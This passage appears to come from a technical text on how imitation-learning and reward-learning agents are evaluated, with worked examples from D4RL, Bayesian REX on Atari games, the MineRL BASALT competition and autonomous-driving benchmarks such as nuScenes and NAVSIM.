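The top of the scale can also mislead, because the expert isn't always the policy that produced the recordings. *D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) provides a widely used collection of recorded behavior with matching simulators. For three simulated walking robots, some recordings come from a random policy, some from a partly trained one, and some mix expert and poor behavior in equal amounts. If a partly trained policy has a scaled score of 0.4, a perfect copy of it also scores 0.4, so a low score can come from the data rather than the learner.

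Fu and colleagues built the collection for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recordings that include rewards but can't try actions itself. Imitation researchers can use the same recordings without the rewards. Fu and colleagues call simulation a compromise, because tests on real systems are hard to standardize and estimates of a new policy's return from old recordings aren't reliable enough. They cite a 2017 competition on placing advertisements that relied on such estimates, where the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset.

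Researchers still evaluate imitation learners using a reward hidden from the learner. Schwarzer and colleagues did this with a robot arm in 2025, and Bajgar and colleagues did it on grids in 2026.

### Choosing settings by the hidden score

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of the neural network or how strongly each example changes it. Researchers commonly train an imitator with many combinations of hyperparameters and keep the combination that gets the highest hidden score. The reward then influences the result even though the learner never sees it.

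Suppose reward A is the hidden reward in the left/right/safe problem, and the demonstrations never reached this choice. One combination of settings happens to produce a policy that goes left, with a scaled score of 1, and another produces a policy that goes right, with a scaled score of −1.14. A researcher who uses the hidden reward to keep the better policy would report a perfect imitator, although neither policy learned anything about the choice. Someone without the reward would have to pick at random and score −0.07 on average.

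Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, object that this practice contradicts the purpose of imitation, because anyone who has the reward could train a policy on it directly. The practice continued after their paper. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) describes a search that evaluated each hyperparameter combination ten times during training and maximized the highest average reward over ten episodes.

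Keeping the best of many results also inflates the score. Suppose 25 combinations all produce policies exactly as good as the expert, but the measured scores vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 25 will be about 1.2 on average. When Hussenot and colleagues tuned behavioral cloning on the reward, it scored 1.24 on a hammering task. They attribute scores clearly above the expert's to this selection, because the learner only tries to copy the expert.

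### Tuning without the reward

Hussenot and colleagues looked for measures that a researcher could use to choose settings without the reward. They tested four substitutes:

- Action error is the average squared difference between the learner's and the expert's actions in the states the expert visited.
- State divergence is the distance between the states that the learner visits and those in the demonstrations. It measures how far one would have to move the first set of states to turn it into the second.
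- Unfamiliarity is the error of a neural network that has learned to predict the output of a second, random network in the expert's states. The error is large in states that don't resemble them.
- Learned return is the return under the reward that the imitator itself constructs during training.

The experiments used behavioral cloning, adversarial imitation in the style of Ho and Ermon, and a third method that reduces a bound on the distance between the learner's and the expert's behavior. In five of the nine tasks, the agent controlled a moving robot, and in the other four it controlled a simulated hand doing jobs such as opening a door. Each pairing of method and task produced 500 trained agents, from 100 random combinations of settings with five random seeds each.

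They then simulated a researcher with a limited budget by drawing 25 of the 100 combinations, picking the best agent by one of the measures, and looking up its true return. They repeated this 100 times for each case.

Of the substitutes for the reward, state divergence worked best for all three methods. When it was used to choose both the method and its settings, the average return was similar to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks. But on the hand tasks, each method did much worse when its settings were chosen using a substitute instead of the reward. A paper that tunes on the reward can therefore greatly overstate how well a method would work when the reward is unknown.

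Action error was less reliable. Unfamiliarity worked well for the moving robots and poorly for the hand. Learned return was usually worse than action error. For adversarial imitation, this may be because the learned reward keeps changing during training, so returns from different runs aren't comparable. Holding back some demonstrations to compute the measures made little difference, which suggests using all of them for training.

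*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) helps to explain why comparing states works better than comparing actions. It proves two bounds on how far the learner's return can fall below the expert's. If the learner's action probabilities differ from the expert's by ε on average in the expert's states, the bound is proportional to √ε / (1 − γ)². If their occupancies differ by ε, the bound is proportional to √ε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factors multiplying √ε are 10,000 and 100. Xu and colleagues measure these differences differently from Hussenot and colleagues, but the same reasoning applies. Comparing states shows where the learner ends up after a mistake, which action error does not capture.

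Another option is to tune on a different task whose reward is available and reuse the settings. The following scaled scores are for settings chosen on Hopper, a one-legged robot:

| | Hopper | Two-legged walker | Humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.19 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Distance-based imitation | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

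Adversarial imitation looks best when tested only on the task it was tuned on, but it nearly fails on two of the other tasks. Tuning on several tasks improved transfer, though Hussenot and colleagues got better results by using state divergence on the task itself than by transferring settings from all the other tasks in the group.

These experiments used skilled demonstrators, which were trained on the hidden reward in at least the five robot tasks. State divergence favors the learner that copies the demonstrator most closely, so it would also favor a close copy of a bad demonstrator. Settings that work with demonstrations from trained programs may not work with human demonstrations. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that the best formula for the learned reward depended on whether the demonstrations came from programs or humans.

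### Predicting the score of half-trained players

A hidden score can also test what a learner believes about the reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did this on five Atari video games with a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. It computes a reward posterior from ranked demonstrations. If R(i) is the total reward over game i, the probability that game j ranks higher is

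exp(β × R(j)) / (exp(β × R(i)) + exp(β × R(j)))

A neural network condenses each screen into 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program adds up the features of each demonstration once and can then check a proposed reward against the rankings without planning or playing the game. It sampled 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning needs more than ten hours of training for a single sample.

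The learner saw 12 mediocre games with the score and the number of remaining lives hidden. However, the games were ranked by their true scores, so the learner still got some information about the reward from 66 pairwise comparisons. In an application, a person would have to supply these comparisons.

To see whether the posterior could judge new policies, Brown and colleagues took four snapshots of a program that was learning from the true score. They also included a policy that does nothing. These are the results for Beam Rider, in which the player shoots at enemy spaceships:

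| | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| Policy B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| Policy C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| Policy D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The predictions rank A to D correctly, even though C and D score higher than the best demonstration, which earned 1,332. But the demonstrations also came from snapshots of a program learning from the score, and policies A to D probably play in a similar style at different skill levels. In such games, players that survive longer tend to score higher, so a reward that mostly measures survival time would also rank the policies correctly.

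A policy that does nothing has a high mean predicted return but a low 5th percentile. In this game, an idle player survives until the emulator stops. Its average predicted reward is only about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for policy D, but it collects this reward for 34 times as long, so its total is higher. The 5th percentile is low because some sampled rewards give idleness a small penalty, which also adds up over nearly 100,000 steps.

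Adversarial imitators can have a similar bias toward survival. Freire and colleagues demonstrated it in two specially built tasks, and *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found signs of it in standard ones. In tasks where episodes can end early, a learned reward that is always positive did much better than the alternatives, unless the program treated the end of an episode as a separate state. The paper suggests that this bias may drive much of the learning. A walking robot can therefore get a good scaled score partly because its training favors staying upright.

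### Players that survive without scoring

An earlier version of Bayesian REX had learned to exploit its own reward in Beam Rider. It moved left and right between two of the enemies' firing lanes, which kept its ship alive for a very long time without destroying much. Brown and colleagues compared its first 2,000 steps with those of two other policies:

| | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
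|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained by Bayesian REX | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Dodging policy | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

The posterior correctly ranks the dodging policy last, but cutting every game off at 2,000 steps removes the advantage of surviving longer. The dodging policy would overtake policy D's total after about 4,000 steps if its rate per step stayed the same.

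The posterior also ranks the policy trained by Bayesian REX far above the one trained on the true score, even though the latter earned more than three times as many points. The Bayesian REX policy was trained to maximize predicted reward, so a high prediction for it is weak evidence that it plays well.

Doing nothing isn't a useful test in every game. In Space Invaders, an idle player dies early, and the posterior correctly gave it a low value. A person who hid behind a barrier without shooting survived longer and got a predicted return of 83.0, despite a true score of 0. Another who shot only at every other column of aliens scored 315 but got a predicted return of 56.2. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the players who had scored most got higher predicted returns than the one who hid.

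### One ranked example of doing nothing

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the 5th percentile didn't expose the idle player either. It was 842.5, compared with 25.3 for policy D. Brown and colleagues then added one ranked segment of 3,000 idle steps to the demonstrations and recomputed the posterior. They also tried two cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty. An ensemble trains five networks separately, and dropout randomly switches off parts of a single network. The last four columns show average predicted returns, with the ensemble's measured relative to policy A:

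| | True score | Bayesian REX | After one idle example | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 338.6 | 24.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 98.9 |
| Policy B | 827.2 | 53.6 | 3.7 | −425.2 | 258.8 |
| Policy C | 872.2 | 56.0 | 3.8 | −336.7 | 277.7 |
| Policy D | 887.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 | −386.3 | 279.6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | −321.7 | −19,817.9 | 16,211.1 |

The original predictions went wrong because, on average, the posterior's predicted reward depended on little more than the number of steps survived. Policy D survived about 2,265 steps, so its predicted reward is 0.025 per step. The idle player's is also 0.025 per step, and policies A to C lie between 0.023 and 0.025.

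One example was enough to correct this because a reward that only counts time makes that example extremely unlikely. At 0.025 per step, 3,000 idle steps earn 75, compared with about 56 for a game like policy D's. With β = 1, the value Brown and colleagues used, the probability of ranking the idle segment below such a game is less than one in ten million.

The correction fixed the error the researchers had tested for. It didn't improve the order of the other policies, since D now ranks below B and C even though the three have similar true scores. The correction may also fail for a player that moves around and survives without scoring.

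In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, an idle policy that never releases the ball initially had an average prediction of 41.2, compared with 13.9 for policy D. A policy trained on the most probable reward had a true score of 401, but the 5th percentile of its predictions was −370.2, the lowest of all. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the demonstrations provided little evidence about games in which the ball reaches the upper bricks. To correct the predictions, Brown and colleagues added two examples, ranking one game by this policy above the demonstrations and one idle game below them. The 5th percentiles were then 289.1 for the good policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

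An evaluator can use an idle player as a baseline even when no one has the true reward, provided doing nothing is obviously bad. In the house-building game, though, the assistant did better by doing nothing than by placing a block on a poor guess. Ranking half-trained policies requires a score or a judge, but it can reveal errors that comparison with an idle player does not. In Seaquest, the ensemble correctly ranked doing nothing last but put policy A, the weakest of the four, above the others. Dropout ranked all four correctly but predicted that doing nothing would earn 58 times as much as the best of them.

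## Minecraft tasks judged by people: human players, cloned behavior and random agents

A simulated robot can earn part of its hidden score just by staying upright. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* cites an experiment in which Hopper, a one-legged robot, received the same positive reward at every step and still reached a score of 1,000, about a third of the expert's. The organizers chose Minecraft because players pursue so many goals in it that the game reveals little about which one the designer intends.

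The first task is to find a cave and end the episode inside it. The second is to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The third is to build an animal pen beside a village house and lure two animals of the same kind into it. The fourth is to build a new house in the village's style without damaging anything. Nobody has written a reward for any of these tasks, so people decide which agent did better.

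### From two recordings to a rating

The organizers held the competition in 2021 and again in 2022. The judging in 2022 went as follows:

1. The organizers ran every agent in the same ten Minecraft worlds and recorded videos.
2. For each comparison, the software picked a task at random and then two agents whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty in the ranking the most. It showed the judge one recording of each, both from the same world.
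3. The judge read the task description and answered specific questions, for example whether each player had created a waterfall and which one had chosen the better place for it.
4. The judge decided which player was better overall, or declared a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice.
5. A rating system called TrueSkill turned all these decisions into one rating per agent and task.

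Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players of online games. It describes each player's skill by an average and a standard deviation, which expresses how uncertain the average is. Heungsub Lee's *TrueSkill* (2018), a Python version of the system, starts every player at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.33. After a match, the winner's average goes up by

σ² / c × surprise, where c = √(σ² + σ′² + 2β²)

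Here σ is the winner's uncertainty and σ′ is the loser's. The constant β, 4.17 by default, allows for luck in a single match. The surprise factor is larger when the weaker player wins. The loser's average falls by the amount the same formula gives with σ′² in front instead of σ².

Suppose a judge compares two new agents and the first wins. Then c is 13.18, and the surprise factor for equal ratings is 0.834, so the winner gains 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.834 = 4.4 points. The new ratings are 29.4 and 20.6, and both uncertainties fall to 7.17. If the judge had declared a draw, both ratings would have stayed at 25 and both uncertainties would have fallen to 6.46.

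Suppose a new agent beats one that also has a rating of 25 but has played so often that its uncertainty is only 1. The new agent gains 5.7 points and the other loses less than 0.1. Graepel and Herbrich (2006) describe this automatic adjustment as a difference from the Elo system used in chess. It is useful in a competition because a few comparisons can place a new agent without changing the other agents' ratings much.

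The gap between two agents' ratings reflects how reliably judges prefer one to the other. If both skills were known exactly, a lead of 4.17 points would mean winning about 76 percent of the time. A very large lead doesn't necessarily mean much better work, since an agent can earn one by building houses that are always slightly nicer.

### Putting four tasks on one scale

TrueSkill gives each agent four ratings, one per task. To combine them, the organizers subtract the average rating of all agents on the task and divide by the spread:

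score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's rating, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. An agent's overall score is the average over the four tasks.

The organizers set a minimum of 1 for σ because dividing by a tiny σ would turn small differences into large ones. This mattered for the house task in 2021, where all scores lay between −0.12 and 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Without the minimum, the top score of 0.18 would have become about 2, although hardly anyone had made progress on the task.

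Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores for 2022:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
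| voggite (third place) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Behavioral cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(Their text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which is neither the average nor the sum of its task scores.)

These scores come from 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges, after the organizers removed 417 low-quality answers. Each of the 17 agents took part in about 90 comparisons per task on average.

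### What each reference adds

The 2021 leaderboard included ten teams and a behavioral-cloning agent, but no human player or random agent. The winning team scored 0.67 and the cloning agent −0.21. These scores show that the winner did better than plain copying, but not how well it did the tasks. Shah and colleagues had to state separately that even on the cave task, the easiest of the four, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

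GoUp's rating is 1.44 below that of the weaker of the two human players entered in 2022, a larger gap than the one between GoUp and the cloning agent. If the random agent is set to 0 and the average of the two humans to 1, GoUp is at 0.57 and the cloning agent at 0.28. The ratings reflect how often judges prefer an agent, so 0.57 doesn't mean that GoUp does 57 percent of the job.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which publishes the recordings and judgments, identifies the human players as two of its own authors, both expert players. They did not supply the demonstrations, most of which came from 20 paid contractors. No contractor's recordings were among the entries, so it is unknown whether a perfect copy of the contractors would score above or below the two experts. The gap between an imitator and the human players shows how much better the task can be done, but part of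 it may lie beyond what an imitator could learn from these demonstrations.

The cloning agent shows what copying alone achieves. In 2021, it learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one, because pouring water is a single action in a recording of thousands, and a learner that predicts the most common actions almost never does it. The 2022 agent was built on a large model that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft, and it could move around the game world from the start, so "behavioral cloning" is a different baseline in each year.

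An agent can beat this one without imitating better. GoUp wrote scripts for the parts of each task that a person can describe, such as putting up walls and doors, and trained detectors on almost 26,000 hand-labeled images to find caves, animals and flat ground. The competition allowed this because the organizers wanted the tasks solved by any method. UniTeam is a more useful comparison for studying imitation. Its agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to the current one and copied what the player did next. It scored 0.45 higher than the cloning agent, using the same demonstrations. In 2021, the team obsidian came second with an imitation method whose only human input was the demonstrations, though its agent also practiced in the game.

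The random agent is a check on the judges. If they clicked without watching, or if all the programs looked equally bad to them, it would score about as well as the others. It scored 1.03 below the cloning agent and was behind it on every task, so the judges could distinguish a weak attempt from random actions. Their written reasons alone would not have shown this, because a program that sorted the reasons into positive, neutral and negative found no significant difference between comparisons involving the random agent and those involving the cloning agent.

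Milani and colleagues recommend the same check for the specific questions. The random agent should do badly on all of them except the one about harming the village, because an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage. The specific questions also reveal a good agent's weaknesses. GoUp created waterfalls about as often as the human players did, but judges thought it chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

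### When judges disagree

In their 2021 proposal, the organizers conceded that human evaluations can't be repeated exactly, since different judges would make somewhat different choices, but they expected a second round to give similar results. They planned to reduce the noise by showing judges examples first and collecting enough comparisons.

The 2021 results only partly supported this. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues say that another evaluation could plausibly rank them differently. TrueSkill's uncertainty was typically about 0.7 per submission and task. Averaging four independent errors of that size leaves an error of up to 0.35, about three times the gap between first and third place.

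Many comparisons also ended in draws, including 80 percent of those in 2021. In 2022 the share was 28 percent for caves, 31 percent for waterfalls and 44 percent for each of the building tasks. Because draws were more common in the building tasks, the organizers collected extra comparisons for them. Milani and colleagues note that the agents had improved, but also that the judges had changed from a few hired contractors to a large group recruited online, so the lower share doesn't prove that the agents had become easier to tell apart. The new judges had to pass a Minecraft quiz, and the organizers found the written justifications very helpful for spotting careless answers.

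Another objection is that judges may care about the wrong things. The organizers replied that this doesn't matter much in a competition, where the aim is to satisfy the judges, but that in a real application someone would have to check that the judgments reflect what is valuable. This seems right, and it means the ratings show only what this group of judges preferred, not whether an agent does what its designer wanted.

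More judges don't help if people want different things. Suppose 55 percent of judges have reward A from the left/right/safe problem and 45 percent have reward B, and each always prefers the action with the higher reward:

| | Share of judges who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| Left against right | 55% |
| Left against safe | 55% |
| Safe against right | 55% |

Left gets the highest rating, but safe has the higher average reward (0.6, compared with 0.55 for left), so the mean-reward policy would play safe. Going left instead of playing safe would lose 0.6 for a judge with reward B, while playing safe instead of going left would lose only 0.4 for a judge with reward A. A simple choice between two recordings gives both judges the same weight. The specific questions in BASALT don't fix this, because none of them measures how much a difference matters to the judge.

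### Scores that depend on who else enters

An agent's score also depends on the other entries, because zero on the scale is the average of all entries. The published 2022 scores are consistent with an average over all 17 agents, including the human players and the random agent. Without the two humans, the average of the remaining 15 would be −0.31, so GoUp's score would rise from 0.73 to 1.04. The spread of scores would also shrink, which could raise GoUp's score further.

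Shah and colleagues say that the scores have no meaning outside the group of agents compared, which makes it pointless to compare the winning scores of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022. Team KAIROS won in 2021 and scored −0.36 in 2022, but it used a different method and faced different opponents, so the scores don't show whether its agent got worse.

With a human player and a random agent in the pool, an evaluator can at least report where an agent lies between them, which doesn't depend on the zero or the spread. Milani and colleagues go further and keep the whole group fixed. They published the recordings of all 17 agents with the judgments, so researchers can run a new agent in the same worlds and have people compare it with the old recordings. This also saves money, since the 2022 judgments cost almost $15,000. They warn that researchers may tune their methods to these tasks, and the leaderboard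 would then show progress that doesn't carry over to others.

### Robot arms compared with each other

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) later used pairwise judgments to compare seven policies for a real robot arm, all trained on recorded robot behavior. In each comparison, an evaluator at one of seven universities chose any scene and task, ran two policies from closely matched starting positions, and judged which did better without knowing which was which. The evaluator also scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100.

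This evaluation compares the seven policies only with each other. It includes no person operating the arm and no random policy. The ratings are centered on zero, so they would stay the same if all seven policies improved by the same amount.

To check the ranking from 612 such comparisons, Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to run the other five policies on each task. This produced 4,284 recordings, whose average progress scores gave what they call an "oracle" ranking. The pairwise ranking agreed with it better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The oracle is a more complete measurement of the same seven policies, not a policy itself. Two sevenths of its recordings come from the pairwise comparisons, and the rest use the same tasks and evaluators. The conventional test had no such overlap, which may explain some of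 the pairwise ranking's better agreement.

The progress scores provide part of what a human reference would, since a score of 100 means the robot finished the task. But they miss some of what evaluators notice. Evaluators often gave two policies the same score and still preferred one because it moved more swiftly or confidently. The scores also depend on the tasks people choose. Atreya and colleagues see an advantage in letting evaluators pick harder tasks as policies get better, but the average progress score could then stay level while the robots improve. Having a person operate the same arm on the same tasks would show whether a low score comes from a hard task or a poor policy.

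## Driving: the recorded human and the car that ignores the road

Nobody can write down the full reward for good driving, but every scene in a driving dataset includes a recording of what a person did there. The simplest way to grade a planner, the program that decides where the car should go, is to give it the same scene and measure how far its path is from the human's. Newer benchmarks score the path by explicit rules about collisions, progress and comfort. Researchers have tested both kinds of score with a planner that receives no information about the road, and it did about as well as the best systems on path distance.

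### Predicting the path without a camera

nuScenes is a dataset of about 1,000 scenes, recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore by cars with cameras and laser scanners. In the usual test, a planner predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds. Evaluators average the distance between its predicted positions and the human's, and count how often the predicted path overlaps another road user. The test is "open-loop", meaning that the planner's choices don't affect what it sees next.

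Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small neural network that receives 21 numbers. Twelve describe the car's position and heading in four past frames, three its velocity, three its acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Two hidden layers of 512 units turn these into six future positions and headings. Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one at a time and compared the results with published figures for UniAD and VAD, two leading planners that use cameras:

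| | Average distance to the human | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Past path only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| With acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| With velocity as well | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| With the command as well | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.31% |

The command reveals part of the answer, because it is "left" if the human ended up more than 2 meters to the left within three seconds. UniAD and VAD received such a command too, so it doesn't explain the network's lead. VAD had fewer collisions, but the difference was two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision test was also too coarse to confirm a difference that small. It divided the ground into half-meter squares, and at that size about 2 percent of the human's own paths counted as collisions, although the car had hit nothing.

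Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path from the inputs, since a human driver had produced it. They also scored every planner with the same code and added a measure of how often the predicted path crosses the edge of the road:

| | Average distance to the human | Collisions | Crossing the road's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
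| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Own-motion network | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD without data on the car's motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD without data on the car's motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

The own-motion network again matched the human's driving most closely. Without data on the car's motion, both camera-based planners matched it less closely than a car that only drives straight, but they stayed on the road far more reliably.

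### Why this counts against the measure

Zhai and colleagues call their own network an "impractical toy". It can't see, so it wouldn't stop for a pedestrian. If such a planner matches the best systems on path distance, a good score on that measure is not evidence of good driving, though those systems may still drive well.

A planner that ignores the road can have a low average error partly because 73.9 percent of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where the current speed nearly determines the path. If the human accelerates at 0.2 meters per second squared, a constant-speed prediction is off by only ½ × 0.2 × 3² = 0.9 meters after three seconds. Situations where the planner has to see its surroundings are rare, so they hardly affect the average. An error of 10 meters in one scene out of a hundred adds 0.1 meters to it.

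Li and colleagues found this effect when they trained their own simple camera-based planner to recognize the road map as well. Its average distance to the human rose from 0.55 to 0.96 meters, but its rate of crossing the road's edge fell from 4.26 to 2.60 percent, and its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent. Turns make up only about 13 percent of the test scenes.

Path distance also treats the recorded path as the only right one. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle 1.5 meters to the left of its center and half pass 1.5 meters to the right. A planner that always passes on the left is 0 meters from half of the recordings and 3 meters from the rest, for an average of 1.5 meters. A planner that drives straight into the obstacle is 1.5 meters from every recording, so it gets the same score.

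When Li and colleagues replaced all of VAD's camera images with blank ones, its average distance from the human's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. When they kept the images but halved the speed it received as input, the distance rose to 3.19 meters. VAD had learned to rely on its speed and made little use of the images. This is a fault in the planner, but nuScenes encourages it because copying the human's path on mostly straight roads rarely requires camera images.

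Adding another measure helps only if a useless policy can't easily score well on it. When its speed input was set to zero, VAD predicted that the car would barely move, and the path it planned crossed the road's edge in 1.23 percent of cases, a lower rate than that of any planner in the table above. Similarly, the idle player in Atari games survived without doing anything. UniAD's optional step for adjusting its path to avoid other road users lowered its collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised its rate of crossing the road's edge from 1.72 to 7.83 percent.

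### Rules instead of a path

The benchmark described in *NAVSIM* (2024) drops path distance. Its designers argue that distance penalizes a safe path merely for differing from the recording. In their test, a planner sees a real scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for a scene is

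no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user makes the whole score zero, and hitting a static object halves it. "Safe distance" is 1 if the car never comes within a set time of a collision. "Progress" compares the distance the car covers along the route with the distance covered by PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the true positions of everything around it.

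The designers still used the human recordings to choose the scenes, although the human is no longer the target. They removed scenes in which a car that keeps its speed and direction scores above 0.8, because these are too easy. They also removed scenes in which the human scores below 0.8, because these may have no acceptable solution or contain labeling errors. The filtering lowered the constant-velocity car's average from 79 to 22 percent and raised the human's from 91 to 95 percent.

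The scores below are out of 100, on the resulting test set of about 12,000 scenes. The PDM-Closed score comes from *Driving on Registers* (2026).

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.6 |
| Own-motion network | 65.6 |
| UniAD | 83.4 |
| TransFuser | 84.0 |
| PDM-Closed | 89.1 |
| Hydra-MDP, winner of the 2024 competition | 91.3 |
| Recorded human | 94.8 |

UniAD now beats the own-motion network by almost 18 points, whereas on nuScenes the network came closer than UniAD to the human's path. This supports the view that the nuScenes result reflected the test more than the systems.

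The selection of scenes makes both ends of this scale hard to interpret. The constant-velocity car scores badly partly because the designers removed the scenes it handles well, so beating it proves little. They didn't filter scenes by how well the own-motion network did, so that network is the more informative baseline. TransFuser scores 0.85 on a scale where constant velocity is 0 and the human is 1, but 0.63 if the own-motion network is 0 instead.

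A car can score higher than the recorded human drivers. They had no collisions, stayed on the road, kept a safe distance and were almost always comfortable, but they covered only 87.5 percent of the reference progress, which is how far PDM-Closed would have driven. The formula gives them (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2 × 0.999) / 12 = 0.948, so they lose points almost entirely for lack of progress. A perfect copy of the human would lose the same points, and a slightly faster car that broke no rule would score higher.

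The designers chose the weights of 5, 5 and 2 following earlier work on rule-based planning. They answer the objection that such weights are arbitrary by pointing out that the top three entries in the 2024 competition keep their ranks if all three terms count equally. They concede that the rules omit some things, including traffic lights and stop signs, and that a planner may do well in four seconds of simulation and still fail when its errors accumulate.

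### A second stage without a human

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presented a successor that addresses some of these gaps. It adds rules about traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and simulated vehicles now react to the planner's car. It also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. Before the test, the designers use the recordings to generate camera images from positions the human never occupied. A planner first drives from the original scene, then from these new positions. The positions closest to where its first path ended get the most weight in the second stage's score, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

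Cao and colleagues compared this method with full simulation, in which the planner repeatedly chooses its next move in response to what has happened. Across 83 planners, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. Path distance had almost no correlation with full simulation.

The leaderboard as of March 2026 includes these scores for 450 difficult scenes. DrivoR is the planner that *Driving on Registers* introduced.

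| | Stayed on the road, first stage | Stayed on the road, second stage | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 42.8% | 59.1% | 11.4 |
| Own-motion network | 55.7% | 51.9% | 14.1 |
| TransFuser, camera-only version | 79.5% | 70.2% | 25.1 |
| DrivoR | 98.2% | 91.6% | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 98.8% | 90.6% | 56.6 |

OpenDriveLab, one of the organizers, lists a winning score of 53.06 for the final round of the 2025 competition. That round used private test data, so the score isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

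The own-motion network now barely beats constant velocity. The second benchmark has harder scenes and multiplies the scores from two stages, so a planner that earns 0.6 in each stage ends up with 0.36. Lower scores on it therefore don't mean that planners in general got worse.

The table has no row for the human because the second stage starts the car from positions that no recorded driver was in, so there is no human path to score. The recorded human can serve as a reference only while the planner stays close to what the human did. Beyond that, PDM-Closed is the strongest reference, but it isn't optimal. It gets a perfect progress score because progress is measured against PDM-Closed itself, and it scores badly on comfort.

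### When the human breaks the rule too

People sometimes break traffic rules for good reasons, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to pass a parked truck. The labels can also be wrong, making a correct drive look like a violation. The original benchmark handled both cases by discarding scenes where the human scored badly. The successor keeps such scenes but ignores any violation that the human also committed there. Evaluations such as the one in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) still apply this filter.

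*FPD-Drive* (2026) gives the thresholds for the driving-direction rule: a car scores 1 if it travels less than 2 meters in the wrong direction, 0.5 for 2 to 6 meters, and 0 beyond that. If the human spends 8 meters in the opposite lane to pass a truck, a planner that does the same would get zero for the entire scene without the filter, but with the filter it gets full marks on this rule. A planner that stays in the opposite lane for 40 meters also gets full marks on the rule, because the filter doesn't compare how serious the two violations are.

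If the human waited behind the truck instead, a planner that finds a safe gap and spends 8 meters in the opposite lane scores zero. Whether an exception is justified depends on what one driver happened to do. This is a milder form of the problem with path distance, since the human no longer determines the best path but still determines which rules apply in each scene.

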